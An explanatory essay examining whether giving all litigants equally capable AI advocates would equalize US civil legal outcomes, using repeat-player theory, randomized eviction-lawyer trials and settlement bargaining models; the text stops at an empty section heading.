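# Would Giving Everyone Equally Capable AI Advocates Equalize Legal Outcomes?

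## What does the claim say, and what would equal outcomes mean?

In US civil courts, people and companies sue one another over rent, debts, injuries and contracts, and each side finds its own lawyer or goes without one. The federal constitution guarantees poor defendants a publicly funded lawyer in criminal cases, but there is no such general guarantee in civil cases. The Supreme Court declined to create one in 1981 for parents about to lose their parental rights, and again in 2011 for parents jailed over unpaid child support. Some states and cities have passed laws that go further. Elsewhere, landlords usually come to court with a lawyer, while tenants usually come alone or not at all.

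An AI advocate is an AI system that advises, drafts, argues or negotiates for one party to a dispute. Chatbots already do some of this work for people who appear in court without a lawyer, known as self-represented or "pro se" litigants. Some lawyers and technologists expect that once such systems are cheap and capable, wealthy and frequent litigants will lose their advantage. In *The tool isn't the problem*, written for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, Butler (2026) sees AI as a chance to "level the legal playing field".

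The best case for this expectation starts with people who will never have a lawyer. In *Rebooting Justice*, Bibas and Barton (2017) argued that courts should assume ordinary parties come without counsel, and should use technology and simpler procedure to make that workable. The Regulatory Review's *The Legal System and Its Reform* cites the book's comparison of legal help to restaurants, in which most people today choose between fine dining (an expensive attorney) and no meal at all.

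Bibas and Barton wrote about online forms, but their argument also applies to AI. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer would otherwise have no help, so a chatbot can help her even if it is much worse than a lawyer. Serving one more tenant also costs the software's provider very little, so nobody has to ration the service as legal aid offices ration their lawyers' hours. Judge Michael Scudder of the Seventh Circuit, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, sees "great promise" in AI for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

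All of this concerns access. The claim that equal advocates would produce equal outcomes also assumes that the advantage of the rich consists mainly of better advocacy, so that it disappears when landlord and tenant use the same system. Bibas and Barton's case for helping people without lawyers could be entirely right even if that assumption is wrong.

The gap in representation is wide. *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that Americans file 20 million civil cases a year and that in 75% of them at least one party has no lawyer. Summers's *Settlements of Adhesion*, a study of eviction cases in Boston, relies on court statistics with a lower total, closer to 14 million filings, of which about 27% are evictions.

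The gap is starkest in evictions. Where no law gives tenants a right to counsel, an average of 83% of landlords and 4% of tenants have a lawyer, according to Pollock's *Right to Counsel*, a 2026 guide for housing advocates. (Pollock coordinates the coalition that compiled the figures and campaigns for such laws; Summers uses the same numbers.) Five states, nineteen cities and two counties have enacted a right to counsel for tenants facing eviction. New York City passed its law in 2017, but the legal aid attorney Sateesh Nori says that up to half of the tenants it covers still come to court without a lawyer. In most places, Pollock reports, more than half of tenants never respond to the complaint. The usual result is a default judgment, which a court enters because the defendant did not respond or appear.

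### Why Galanter thought lawyers would not be enough

The classic reason to doubt that equal advocates would produce equal outcomes comes from Galanter (1974). In *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead*, he asked when litigation can redistribute anything, and he started with the parties, whereas most legal scholars started with the rules. He distinguished one-shotters, who are rarely in court, from repeat players, who litigate many similar cases. A divorcing spouse, an injured driver and a person accused of a crime are one-shotters. An insurance company, a finance company and a prosecutor are repeat players. The two types are ends of a scale that does not depend on wealth, though most American repeat players are also larger and richer than the people they face.

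A typical repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough resources to think about the whole run of them. A one-shotter's claim tends to be either enormous relative to his means (the injury victim) or too small to be worth pursuing (the customer sold short weight). Galanter listed nine advantages that follow for repeat players:

1. They know what is coming, so they write the form contract, demand the security deposit and build the record before any quarrel starts.
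2. They develop expertise, have specialists at hand and spend little on starting each new case.
3. They get to know the clerks and other court staff. In one court that Galanter cites, the clerk scheduled cases so that the big creditors did not have to come in every day.
4. They have a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes their threats and final offers believable.
5. They can play the odds. An insurer that defends a thousand claims can gamble on each of them, while the claimant has to guard against losing everything.
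6. They can lobby for favourable rules.
7. They can play for rules in court as well, by settling the cases likely to make bad law for them and fighting the ones likely to make good law.
8. They can tell which rules will change anything on the ground and which will stay symbolic.
9. They can pay to see that the rules they like take effect.

An AI advocate would give a tenant the expertise, and probably most of the judgment about which rules matter in practice. It could explain a lease before she signs it, though it could not make the landlord change a clause. It would not give her a thousand other cases to spread her risk across, or a reason to care what precedent her case sets. Galanter conceded that the one-shotter has one advantage. Since he expects no further dealings with his opponent, he can fight all out without fear of reprisal, provided he can do damage and convince the other side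 that he will. An AI that could draft legal documents at little cost would make that threat easier to believe.

Galanter acknowledged that lawyers help, citing studies in which car-accident claimants with attorneys recovered money more often, and in larger amounts, than comparable claimants without them. Lawyers are also repeat players, but professional ethics limit how far a specialist in tenants' cases can stand in for the organization that tenants lack. A company's lawyer may advise giving up one case to protect the next hundred, but a lawyer for a hundred separate tenants may not sacrifice one tenant's case to help the others. An AI system that advises a hundred thousand tenants would face the same limit if courts held it to a lawyer's duties.

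The courts are also passive, so each side must bring its own evidence and press its own case. They are overloaded too, so cases take a long time. Delay favours whoever already holds the money, usually the repeat player, who arranged the transaction that way.

Galanter then compared four kinds of reform. New rules alone do little if nobody invokes them. After Detroit tenants gained new defences against eviction, they raised them in 3% of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97%. More courts and judges would cut delay, which helps claimants. More and better legal services would lower costs, remove the repeat player's advantage in expertise and help the weaker side win more cases. But one-shotters would still have to accept smaller settlements because of delay and risk, and the extra litigation might lengthen the delay.

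He expected the widest effects from organizing the weaker parties into groups that can act as repeat players, such as tenant unions or the NAACP in its campaign of test cases. Such a group can get a rule changed and then pay to have it enforced. A class action, in which many claimants sue together, works partly by raising the stakes until the company can no longer treat the case as one of many.

The Detroit figures can also support the optimists, since the tenants had defences but no one to raise them. So can the account of a New York poverty lawyer whom Galanter quotes. The lawyer said a welfare department could buy off one claimant without changing its practice, but a thousand claims at once changed the practice whether or not the written law changed. AI advocates could produce that many claims. But the lawyer said the claimants also became more organized as the caseload grew, so it is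 hard to tell how much each contributed to the change.

Galanter called his assertions speculative and tentative. Twenty-five years later, a commentator objected in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown that repeat play matters in litigation. Researchers have since measured the advantages of frequent litigants in several settings, with mixed results. Galanter's essay is best read as a list of places to look for advantages that would remain even if both sides had equally capable lawyers.

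### Parity of advocates and other kinds of parity

Advocacy parity means that both sides have equally skilled advocates, whatever else differs between them. Suppose a landlord and a tenant consult the same AI system about the same unpaid rent. Both learn that a broken boiler may be a defence. The landlord can pay an engineer to testify that the boiler worked, but the tenant cannot afford her own expert. The landlord keeps the rent ledger and the repair log, so the tenant's advocate must ask for documents that the landlord's advocate already has. The hearing is on a weekday morning, so the tenant has to miss work, while the landlord's agent attends as part of the job. Only the tenant can lose a home, as Pollock points out, which gives her more reason than the landlord to accept a poor deal rather than risk a hearing.

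Equally capable advocates may shrink some of these gaps, since a good advocate knows which documents to demand and can ask for a remote hearing. Differences in money and in what each side stands to lose are harder to reduce with advice.

### What would count as an equal outcome?

"Equal outcomes" can mean at least three things. The simplest is equal win rates, with tenants winning about as often as landlords and borrowers as often as lenders. Win rates are easy to count, but equalizing them is a poor goal, because a fair court should nearly always find for a landlord who files only against tenants who owe rent and have no defence.

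A more demanding reading is an equal ability to enforce a right. It covers people who never sue because they do not know that they have a claim, and people who win but are never paid. In a survey that Galanter cites of 195 individuals who had won in Manhattan small claims courts, only half collected their judgments. Generative AI may matter most before any case begins, when a person decides whether to turn a grievance into a lawsuit. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in federal court without lawyers, focuses on that decision. However, equal enforcement is hard to use as a measure, because nobody records the claims that people never bring, and failures to enforce have many causes that no advocate can affect.

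A standard between these two is that equally strong cases should get equal results. A tenant whose claim is as good as a landlord's should do as well with it, and two tenants with the same defence should fare alike whoever their opponents are. This is the useful test here because it holds fixed the merits, which alone ought to decide a case, and counts any remaining difference as an advantage of the party. It also applies to settlements and defaults, where most disputes end. The Boston settlements that Summers studied clearly fail this test. Massachusetts law provides many grounds for reducing the rent a tenant owes, yet only 0.1% of the tenants without lawyers got any reduction, and the terms varied with the landlord's law firm, whatever the merits of the case.

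### Why win rates mislead

A party's outside option is what it gets if no settlement is reached. For a plaintiff, that is the chance of winning times the sum at stake, minus the cost of going to trial. A defendant faces the same product plus its own costs. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, review the best-known model built on this idea, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984. In the model a case goes to trial only when

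P(plaintiff) − P(defendant) > (C − S) / J

Each P is one side's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake. If $10,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $3,000 more in total than a settlement, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's.

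Gaps that large mostly arise in close cases. Suppose the two sides misjudge the facts to about the same degree, and the defendant reads them as one standard error less favourable to the plaintiff than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff thinks the case sits exactly on the legal line, the two sides estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points, and a trial is likely. If the plaintiff thinks the case is hopeless, the estimates might be 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points, and a trial is unlikely. The cases that reach a decision are therefore not a random sample of disputes, which scholars call a selection effect. Priest and Klein predicted that, with equal stakes and accurate estimates, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whatever the legal standard.

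The evidence for selection is much stronger than the evidence for a 50% win rate. In a study of medical malpractice files that Klerman and Lee describe, expert reviewers judged which claims involved a real medical error. Of those claims, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the rest. Klerman found an older example in thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the prosecutions that had not settled and 37% in those that had. But one study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection. Most studies find win rates other than 50%, and about two thirds of American cases settle, not the 99% that Priest and Klein inferred. Klerman and Lee conclude that trial win rates still provide some information about the law, so it makes sense to use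 them cautiously.

An invented example shows how misleading they can be. In each of two towns, 100 tenants claim back a $1,000 deposit. Sixty of the claims are good, forty are bad, and the judges decide every case correctly. In Eastville, only the landlords can wait for a ruling. A tenant with a good claim would win $1,000 in court, but lost pay, months of delay and a loan for her next deposit would cost her $600, so going to court is worth $400 to her. Her landlord would lose $1,000 plus $100 of staff time in court, but he offers only $400, and most such tenants accept. In Westville, the two sides have equal skill, money and patience. Nearly all the landlords who are in the wrong pay in full, while some tenants with bad claims insist on a ruling.

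| | Eastville (unequal parties) | Westville (equal parties) |
|---|---|---|
| Good claims that settle | 50, at $400 each | 55, at $1,000 each |
| Bad claims that tenants drop | 30 | 20 |
| Claims that go to trial | 10 good, 10 bad | 5 good, 20 bad |
| Tenants' win rate at trial | 50% | 20% |
| Average payment on a good claim, before costs | $500 | $1,000 |

In Eastville, a tenant with a good claim gets half of what she is owed on average, while a landlord with a good defence keeps every dollar. Trial results alone would not show this, and would make Eastville look fair and Westville rigged. An AI advocate could help the Eastville tenants somewhat by taking over the paperwork, which would raise their outside option a little, and by pointing out that the landlord stands to lose $1,100 and might well pay more than $400. But it could not delay the date when their next deposit is due.

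Applying the equal-merits test to real cases requires a way to hold merit constant. Experts can grade the files, as the malpractice reviewers did, but that is slow and depends on complete files, and a tenant who defaulted may have left almost nothing in hers. Offering advocates by lottery avoids the grading, because good and bad cases fall about evenly into the groups with and without an offer. Any sizeable difference in results then comes from the offer. This shows how much an advocate changes results, but not how far those results still are from what the law would give.

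## How much did outcomes change when people were given lawyers at random?

Legal aid offices in the United States can't help everyone who asks. In 2009, the federally funded offices turned away one person for each person they helped, according to a report cited in Greiner and Pattanayak's *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012). A few offices have let researchers choose clients by lottery. Most of these trials took place in eviction courts, where a tenant who wins the lottery goes from having no lawyer to having one, usually against a landlord who already has one. These trials are the nearest thing to a direct test of equal advocacy with human advocates.

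### Why chance has to decide

People with lawyers usually do better in court than people without them, as the car-accident claimants in Galanter's essay did. But lawyers and clients choose each other, so this comparison can overstate or understate what lawyers achieve. A busy lawyer takes the cases she can win. A tenant who finds a lawyer may be the kind who keeps receipts and arrives on time, or she may be in worse trouble than her neighbours. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of studies of what lawyers achieve in civil cases and found only two credible, both randomized. They considered the rest untrustworthy, though not necessarily wrong.

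A lottery can hand out only offers. Some winners never sign the papers, and some losers find a lawyer elsewhere, so a trial produces two numbers. The effect of the offer is the difference between everyone who won and everyone who lost, whether or not they ended up with a lawyer. A city that is thinking of funding a program needs this number, since it cannot make tenants accept. The effect of actually having a lawyer follows from it:

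effect of a lawyer = effect of the offer / rise in the share of people with a lawyer

In a Memphis trial described below, offering tenants a lawyer cut eviction judgments by 13.9 percentage points and raised the share of tenants with a lawyer from the program by 61 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimate that having one of these lawyers cut eviction judgments by about 23 points. This estimate assumes that the offer had no effect on tenants who did not take it up, and it applies only to tenants who accept a lawyer when offered one.

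### The Manhattan trial

Between September 1993 and June 1994, a paralegal at Manhattan Housing Court approached poor tenants in line at the clerk's office whose landlords were suing them for unpaid rent. A lottery decided which of those who wanted a lawyer would get one. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) used court records to follow 134 tenants who won the lottery and 134 who did not. The lawyers were volunteers from 17 firms who did not specialize in housing, but legal aid staff trained them and helped plan each case. The same three judges heard both groups. The court picked judges known for helping tenants without lawyers, which if anything should have narrowed the gap between the groups.

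Landlords won judgments against 32% of the tenants who were randomly offered a lawyer and 52% of those who were not. Tenants offered a lawyer also defaulted or missed court less often (16% against 28%). Seron and colleagues lead with a larger gap: landlords won judgments against 22% of the tenants who had a lawyer and 51% of those who had none. These figures seem to compare tenants by whether they ended up with a lawyer, which chance did not fully decide. Only 56% of the tenants offered a lawyer got one, because the project at first set aside simpler-looking cases for a paralegal's help or brief advice. The staff later stopped doing this because they could not tell which cases needed a lawyer. Dividing the offer's 20-point effect by the 52-point rise in representation implies that a lawyer cut judgments by about 38 points, more than the 29-point gap between tenants with and without lawyers.

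Cases took longer for people randomly chosen to get lawyers than for those who weren't (111 days against 82). But fewer of their cases had motions after judgment, such as requests for more time to pay or to undo a harsh settlement (13% against 29%).

This trial recruited tenants who were in line at the courthouse to answer their landlords' petitions. It therefore did not include tenants who never respond, who are the majority in most places.

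### Why other trials found less

Greiner and Pattanayak ran their own lottery to decide which of 207 people claiming unemployment benefits would be offered help from law students at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau. The claimants were awaiting a new hearing before an administrative judge. The offer made no statistically significant difference to whether they won, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest gain. It also delayed the decision by about two weeks. The delay probably did some harm, since the state had wrongly refused benefits to about a third of the Bureau's clients and would eventually pay them.

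Greiner and Pattanayak offered several possible explanations. People who manage to find the Bureau may be unusually capable, the legal questions may be fairly simple, or the judges may run their hearings in a way that people can handle alone.

In 1972 Stapleton and Teitelbaum published two randomized trials of lawyers for children accused of delinquency, in courts they called Zenith and Gotham. Offers of a lawyer cut findings of delinquency from 56% to 40% in Zenith but had no measurable effect in Gotham. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) recounts that Stapleton and Teitelbaum traced the difference to Gotham's informal, judge-dominated hearings, in which lawyers could not press objections.

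Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran two eviction trials in Massachusetts at about the same time, with conflicting results. Both compared full representation with limited help, so neither measured the effect of a lawyer on tenants who would otherwise get no help. In the Housing Court trial, every tenant first either attended a class on eviction procedure, with help filling in the court forms, or met a legal aid attorney. Then 85 were offered a lawyer for the whole case, and 99 were referred to a program in which a lawyer would help them negotiate on the day of the hearing. The first group averaged 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and the second about 1.7. The groups kept their homes at similar rates, and no other substantive outcome differed significantly, though a trial of this size could detect only large effects.

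In the District Court trial, most people likewise had a class and help with forms before the lottery, but this time an offer of full representation made a big difference (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy 2013, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*). About two thirds of the people offered it kept their homes, compared with about a third of the others. In cases mainly about money, those offered it received payments or rent waivers worth 9.4 months' rent on average, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

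The courts worked differently. In Housing Court, almost no dispute reached the judge until both sides had met with a housing specialist, a court employee who looked into the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Only 7 of the 137 cases that got to court had a hearing with evidence. Even a tenant without a lawyer therefore met with someone who knew the law, though the specialist did not represent her.

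The clients differed too. The legal aid office in the District Court trial put substantial resources into finding people for whom limited help would not be enough, while the Housing Court attorneys did little screening. Either difference could explain the results.

Economists also disagree about a trial that California ran in 2015. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, say it was large enough to be informative and that its finding of no effect on eviction orders is precise. Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, find it hard to interpret and question its validity. They consider their own Memphis trial better able to detect an effect on evictions than any before it.

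### Memphis, with and without rental assistance

A tenant who owes rent has few defenses under Tennessee law. The landlord can start an eviction over any unpaid amount, and the tenant cannot cite the landlord's failure to make repairs unless she gave notice before she stopped paying. In Shelby County, which includes Memphis, 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants have a lawyer. Caspi and Rafkin worked there with The Works, a housing nonprofit that had a grant to pay for lawyers but could not serve everyone who applied.

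One experiment offered a lawyer by lottery to 307 tenants and compared them with 833 who got only an email with basic information about their rights. The tenants had incomes of about $1,300 a month, paid more than $900 of that in rent and owed about $2,000 in back rent.

Sixteen lawyers took the cases. Two worked full time for The Works, and the other 14 were outside lawyers who practiced in fields such as estates and personal injury. The outside lawyers received brief training and earned $250 to $325 a case, according to The Works's own report on the program, which Pollock's coalition has posted.

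Within 180 days of the landlord's filing, 61% of the comparison group had an eviction judgment against them. Having a lawyer cut that figure by 22.5 percentage points. It also reduced the average amount the court ordered a tenant to pay by $1,196, from $2,311. The share of cases that ended in a dismissal or formal settlement rose by 17 points, from 32%.

The two eviction specialists did only slightly better than the estate lawyers. They obtained more continuances (postponements of the hearing), but their clients did not have significantly fewer judgments against them. The comparison is rough because Caspi and Rafkin did not randomly assign lawyers to tenants, though the two groups of clients had similar recorded characteristics. Still, if Memphis tenants mainly lacked expertise in eviction law, the estate lawyers should have done noticeably worse.

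#### The end of the rent money

For the first part of the trial, Memphis had a $100 million pandemic fund that paid tenants' overdue rent and usually a month or more of future rent. It made its last payments on December 31, 2022, about halfway through the trial. While the money lasted, having a lawyer lowered the rate of eviction judgments at 180 days by 37 percentage points, from 57%. Afterwards the effect was 8 points, with a standard error of 6.9, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The true effect could be as large as 21 points, so the trial does not show that lawyers achieved nothing without the fund.

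The lawyers certainly delayed evictions. Thirty days after the filing, tenants with a lawyer were still 18.6 percentage points less likely to have a judgment against them, and Caspi and Rafkin estimate that a lawyer gave the average tenant about 21 more days in the home.

The fund made lawyers more effective. Applicants needed a lease and a record of the debt, and often the landlord's cooperation. A lawyer could speed up the payment through the court, get the hearing postponed until it came, and press the landlord to drop the case in return. A lawyer's assurance that the money was coming was also more credible than a tenant's. Having a lawyer raised the chance of a payment by about 24 percentage points. Rental assistance without a lawyer also seems to do little, since Caspi and Rafkin cite two studies in which it had small effects on eviction.

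Their theory of bargaining explains why the fund's closing is so informative. Landlord and tenant settle when a deal leaves both better off than going to court. In the theory, a more skilful negotiator gets her side a larger share of the gain but does not change whether there is a gain. So if lawyers reduce the number of judgments, they must have changed what the landlord or the tenant could expect without a deal. The fund improved what the tenant could expect, and most of the lawyers' effect disappeared when it closed.

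#### How far to trust the comparison

Tenants were chosen at random to get an offer, but the fund closed for everyone at once, so anything else that changed around the start of 2023 could in principle explain the drop. Caspi and Rafkin looked for such changes and found none that would explain it. They also found that the lawyers asked for postponements as often as before, which suggests the lawyers were working in the same way.

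In another check, Caspi and Rafkin looked only at the months when the fund was open. The offer of a lawyer cut judgments by 21 points in those months, compared with 4 points later. When they controlled for who had received a payment, the 21-point drop shrank to 14 points in their simplest analysis and about 9 in their fullest. By this estimate, the payments explain between 41% and 72% of the drop.

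This check could mislead because people who got payments differ from people who did not. In other research, Rafkin found that tenants on good terms with their landlords were more likely to get through the application, and such tenants might have avoided eviction anyway. To address this, the two economists used the fund's backlogs. Tenants who applied in busy weeks were less likely to be paid, for reasons that had little to do with their cases. This method gave a similar answer, but it is valid only if nothing else about evictions changed between busy and quiet weeks.

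Caspi and Rafkin planned the split before they could see how it would turn out. According to the trial's registration, *The Effects of Legal Assistance on Evictions* (2023), they first registered it on December 21, 2022, ten days before the fund closed. By then, some tenants had been through the lottery and some court results were in, but the plan already included the comparison.

Greiner interviewed both economists in May 2026, when the study was still a working paper, for *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of his podcast Proof Over Precedent. Their newer figures are starker: while the fund was open, 63% of tenants without an offer had a judgment against them by 180 days, compared with 20% of those with a lawyer. After it closed, the economists could not detect a difference between the groups. They now say that the payments explain about half of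 the drop.

They had also pooled the published eviction trials, and estimated that the availability of rental assistance accounts for a little over half of the variation in results. Lawyers in the Manhattan trial could also get emergency rent money for their clients. Rental assistance is a plausible explanation for why the trials disagree, but the evidence comes from very few trials, and Rafkin says it does not explain all the differences.

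#### Deals outside court

Court records don't show private arrangements, such as a tenant leaving under pressure before any judgment, or agreeing to pay in instalments and staying. Caspi and Rafkin therefore surveyed tenants at least four months after they applied. About two thirds of those who answered had been evicted, and more than a third of those evicted had no judgment against them. More than half of those who answered had offered the landlord a payment or promised one for later. Having a lawyer made little measurable difference to whether tenants moved, tried to bargain or paid the landlord out of their own pockets.

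The survey evidence is thin because only 439 tenants answered, 39% of those the researchers tried to reach. Tenants in the lawyer group were 8 percentage points more likely to answer than those in the comparison group, and tenants with a judgment against them were 12 points less likely to answer than the rest. Nonrespondents were therefore not a random sample, and the survey could have missed a real effect on private bargaining. It is somewhat reassuring that the survey and court records give almost identical estimates where they cover the same outcome. The findings on judgments do not depend on the survey, because the court data cover 98% of the tenants.

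Tenants also care about things other than judgments. After the fund had closed, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, and carried out some of the choices. On average, the applicants valued a lawyer at $691, about twice what one cost, and 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000. When asked why, 63% said a lawyer would reduce stress and 56% wanted help with negotiating, but only 39% expected a lawyer to fight the eviction in court.

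One tenant, who used a wheelchair, knew he would lose his home even with a lawyer. The delays his lawyer won gave him time to find an accessible apartment, and he said he would rather have had the lawyer than $1,000.

#### A trial in Tulsa

In another trial, in Tulsa, Oklahoma, a coin flip picked two of four similar ZIP codes to get free eviction lawyers from September 2022. The program went citywide in April 2024. In *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context*, Billy and Sukhatme (2025) expected 7,000 to 9,000 cases, many more than in Memphis.

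However, randomly choosing among four neighbourhoods does much less to separate the lawyers' effect from other influences than a lottery among a thousand tenants. If a big apartment complex in one of the chosen ZIP codes changed hands, the effect of the sale would be mixed up with the effect of the lawyers. Billy and Sukhatme therefore plan to compare trends before and after the program started, as they would without random assignment. When they registered the study in October 2025, they had not yet looked at the data from the program period.

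### When a whole city gets lawyers

Landlords have no reason to change how they do business when a lottery gives lawyers to a few hundred tenants, but they might if every poor tenant had a right to counsel. New York City phased in its right-to-counsel program by ZIP code starting in 2017, so researchers could compare areas that had it with areas still waiting for it.

According to Collinson and colleagues, Cassidy and Currie found that legal assistance for New York tenants cut eviction orders by 32 percentage points and made cases last nearly three months longer. The effect is close to the one in Memphis while the fund was open. New York law gives tenants more defences, such as that the landlord is overcharging them, claiming a debt that is too old, or neglecting the apartment. The Furman Center, a housing research centre at New York University, also found suggestive evidence that the program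 reduced the number of tenants who never answer and made default judgments less likely among them.

Cassidy and Currie cautioned that it was "conceivable that having a lawyer may only delay the inevitable" for families, because a lawyer does not remove whatever brought the family to court (Princeton University, 2022).

Delay costs landlords money because tenants who have stopped paying stay longer. Collinson and colleagues estimate the extra cost at no less than $14 to $18 per tenant per month. To see whether landlords passed it on, they compared rents advertised on the listing site StreetEasy for apartments near the border between ZIP codes that got the program at different times. Within two years, advertised rents had risen $22 to $38 a month (0.9% to 1.6%) more on the side with the program. The increase was larger where evictions had been more common. The credit records of new tenants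 showed no sign that landlords had become pickier.

Their model of whether tenants as a group were better off treats a right to counsel as insurance. Every tenant pays a little more rent, and those who lose their income get more time in their homes and a better chance of avoiding a judgment. Even counting the value of that insurance, the average tenant household loses the equivalent of nearly $12 a month. The benefits in court would have to be more than twice as large for the average household to gain.

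The rent increase is better established than the loss. The estimate of the loss depends on assumptions about how much tenants dislike risk, and on advertised rents, which people looking for a new home pay. Collinson and colleagues found broadly similar effects on court results and rents in Connecticut. *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (Abramson, 2026) uses a different model and also concludes that making evictions harder raises rents and leaves renters worse off. In the same model, rental assistance helps renters because it makes them less likely to fall behind on rent.

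Evidence from England and Wales, where the government cut legal aid drastically, is more favourable to public lawyers. The economist Juliet-Nil Uraz found that areas exposed to the cuts had more eviction filings, court orders, homelessness and deaths afterwards, according to *Juliet-Nil Uraz on public legal assistance* (2026), an American Economic Association interview. Uraz studied the removal of a service that covered many kinds of legal trouble, while the New York studies looked at the introduction of one for evictions alone, so both results can be right.

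Landlords are not always much richer than their tenants. Caspi and Rafkin point out that many landlords in the Memphis trial were small or middle-income. The Supreme Court's 2011 child-support case raised a similar concern, that a lawyer for a poor parent who owes support could delay money that the other parent needs, even when that parent is hardly better off.

Even in Washington State, which has guaranteed legal representation to poor tenants, only 45% of evicted tenants had a lawyer, compared with 97% of landlords, according to PRB, a population research organization.

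### What the trials imply for AI counsel

None of these trials made the two sides equal. The volunteer lawyers in Manhattan did not specialize in housing, and many people randomly selected for a lawyer in Manhattan and Memphis never got one. In the Massachusetts Housing Court trial, only 57% of the landlords and other owners who had already sued had a lawyer on record, so the offer sometimes left the tenant better represented than the owner.

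The trials also left landlords' representation unchanged. If everyone had AI advocates, landlords would use them too, although those who already have a lawyer would probably gain less. The trials measure what happens when only the tenant gains a lawyer, so they are more likely to overstate than understate what equal AI advocates would do for the tenants who took part.

The trials could understate the effect of having an advocate for tenants who did not take part, because everyone in the eviction trials had either come to court or asked for help. An AI advocate on a phone could reach some of the tenants who do neither and lose by default, but only if they used it.

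For now, a chatbot's help looks more like the limited help in Massachusetts than like a lawyer. It can explain the procedure and fill in the forms, but it cannot go to court with the tenant. In the court where staff explained the law and pushed both sides to talk, limited help was about as good as a lawyer. In the other court, where the legal aid office had picked clients who needed more help, it was far worse. How much an AI advocate achieves may therefore depend heavily on the court and on whether the AI can also negotiate and argue.

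In Memphis, about 200 tenants who lost the lottery got a counsellor, a law student or social worker who coached them but did not go to court or talk to the landlord. Caspi said in the podcast interview that this help was not enough. But the counsellors reached many of these tenants long after their cases were over, so we can learn little from the comparison about an assistant that is available from the first day.

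The Memphis lawyers helped tenants partly by advocating for them and partly by connecting them to money. An AI advocate could do much of this work. It could find a fund, complete the application in an evening and draft the request for a postponement. Caspi thinks tenants might manage that request without full representation, and Greiner wondered whether assuring a landlord that a payment is on its way takes a law degree. But the landlord has to believe the assurance, and may trust a local lawyer more than a message written by a tenant's software.

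Neither a lawyer nor an AI advocate can apply to a rent fund that has closed. The Memphis lawyers knew as much law in 2023 as in 2022, but their clients still lost most of the advantage within six months. An AI advocate for a Tennessee tenant who owes rent would face the same limit, and might win her a few weeks. In New York it would have more defences to raise. Greiner pointed out that a state could give advocates more ways to help tenants by changing its eviction law, which would partly substitute for a rent fund.

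If AI advocates won every tenant a few more weeks at home, landlords everywhere would have the same reason to raise rents as New York's landlords had. Cheaper legal work for landlords would offset part of the cost, but not the unpaid rent.

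## What decides the terms of a settlement?

Few eviction cases reach a trial. In the Boston Housing Court, Summers reports, 56% end in a settlement and 4% go to trial. In nearly all the rest, the tenant defaults or the landlord drops the case. To equalize outcomes, equally capable AI advocates would mostly have to change what people agree to.

### The settlement range

Economists who study lawsuits start from the two sides' outside options. A plaintiff should refuse any offer worth less to her than a trial, and a defendant should refuse to pay more than a trial would cost him in all. Any sum between these limits leaves both sides better off than a trial would:

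P × J − plaintiff's costs ≤ settlement ≤ P × J + defendant's costs

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning, on which both sides here agree, and J is the sum at stake. If the two sides bargain equally well, a reasonable guess is that they meet in the middle:

midpoint = P × J + (defendant's costs − plaintiff's costs) / 2

Suppose a customer sues a company for $10,000 and has a 50% chance of winning, so her claim is worth $5,000 on its merits. A trial would cost her $3,000 but the company only $1,000, because its lawyers handle such claims every week.

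| | Her minimum | The company's maximum | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lawyers ($3,000 and $1,000) | $2,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| AI advocates ($200 each) | $4,800 | $5,200 | $5,000 |
| Human lawyers, and waiting costs her $1,500 | $500 | $6,000 | $3,250 |
| AI advocates, and waiting costs her $1,500 | $3,300 | $5,200 | $4,250 |

With human lawyers, she loses $1,000 of her claim's value, half the difference between her costs and the company's. If AI advocates cut both sides' costs to $200, the difference disappears and the midpoint rises to $5,000.

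But suppose she also needs the money now, and waiting a year for a trial would cost her $1,500 in interest and late fees. The AI advocates still raise her settlement by $1,000, from $3,250 to $4,250, but that is $750 less than the claim is worth. An AI advocate could file her papers promptly, but it could not move her up the court's queue or lend her money.

The range also limits how much good bargaining can achieve. With human lawyers and no waiting cost, the range is $4,000 wide, so a very tough negotiator could win $2,000 more than the midpoint. With AI advocates, it is only $400 wide. Cheap advocates therefore make bargaining skill less valuable, except where one side cannot wait. Her waiting cost widens the range to $1,900, with all of the added room at the low end.

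A narrow range also means that a smaller disagreement about the odds can prevent a settlement. Under the Priest and Klein condition, and ignoring the cost of settling, the customer and the company with human lawyers would go to trial only if their estimates of her chances differed by more than 40 percentage points. With AI advocates, the threshold would be 4 points. Cheap advocates could therefore lead to more trials, unless they also bring the two estimates closer together.

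So far the advocate has changed only what a trial costs. For people who would otherwise have no lawyer, the bigger effect is probably on P, their chance of winning. Suppose the customer would win half the time with a competent advocate but only one time in five by herself, and that a trial costs each side $200 either way. She would settle for about $5,000 with the advocate, compared with about $2,000 alone. The $3,000 difference is three times what she gained from lower legal fees in the first example. She would get it only if the AI could do most of what a lawyer does at trial and the company believed that it could.

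### Deals struck in bulk

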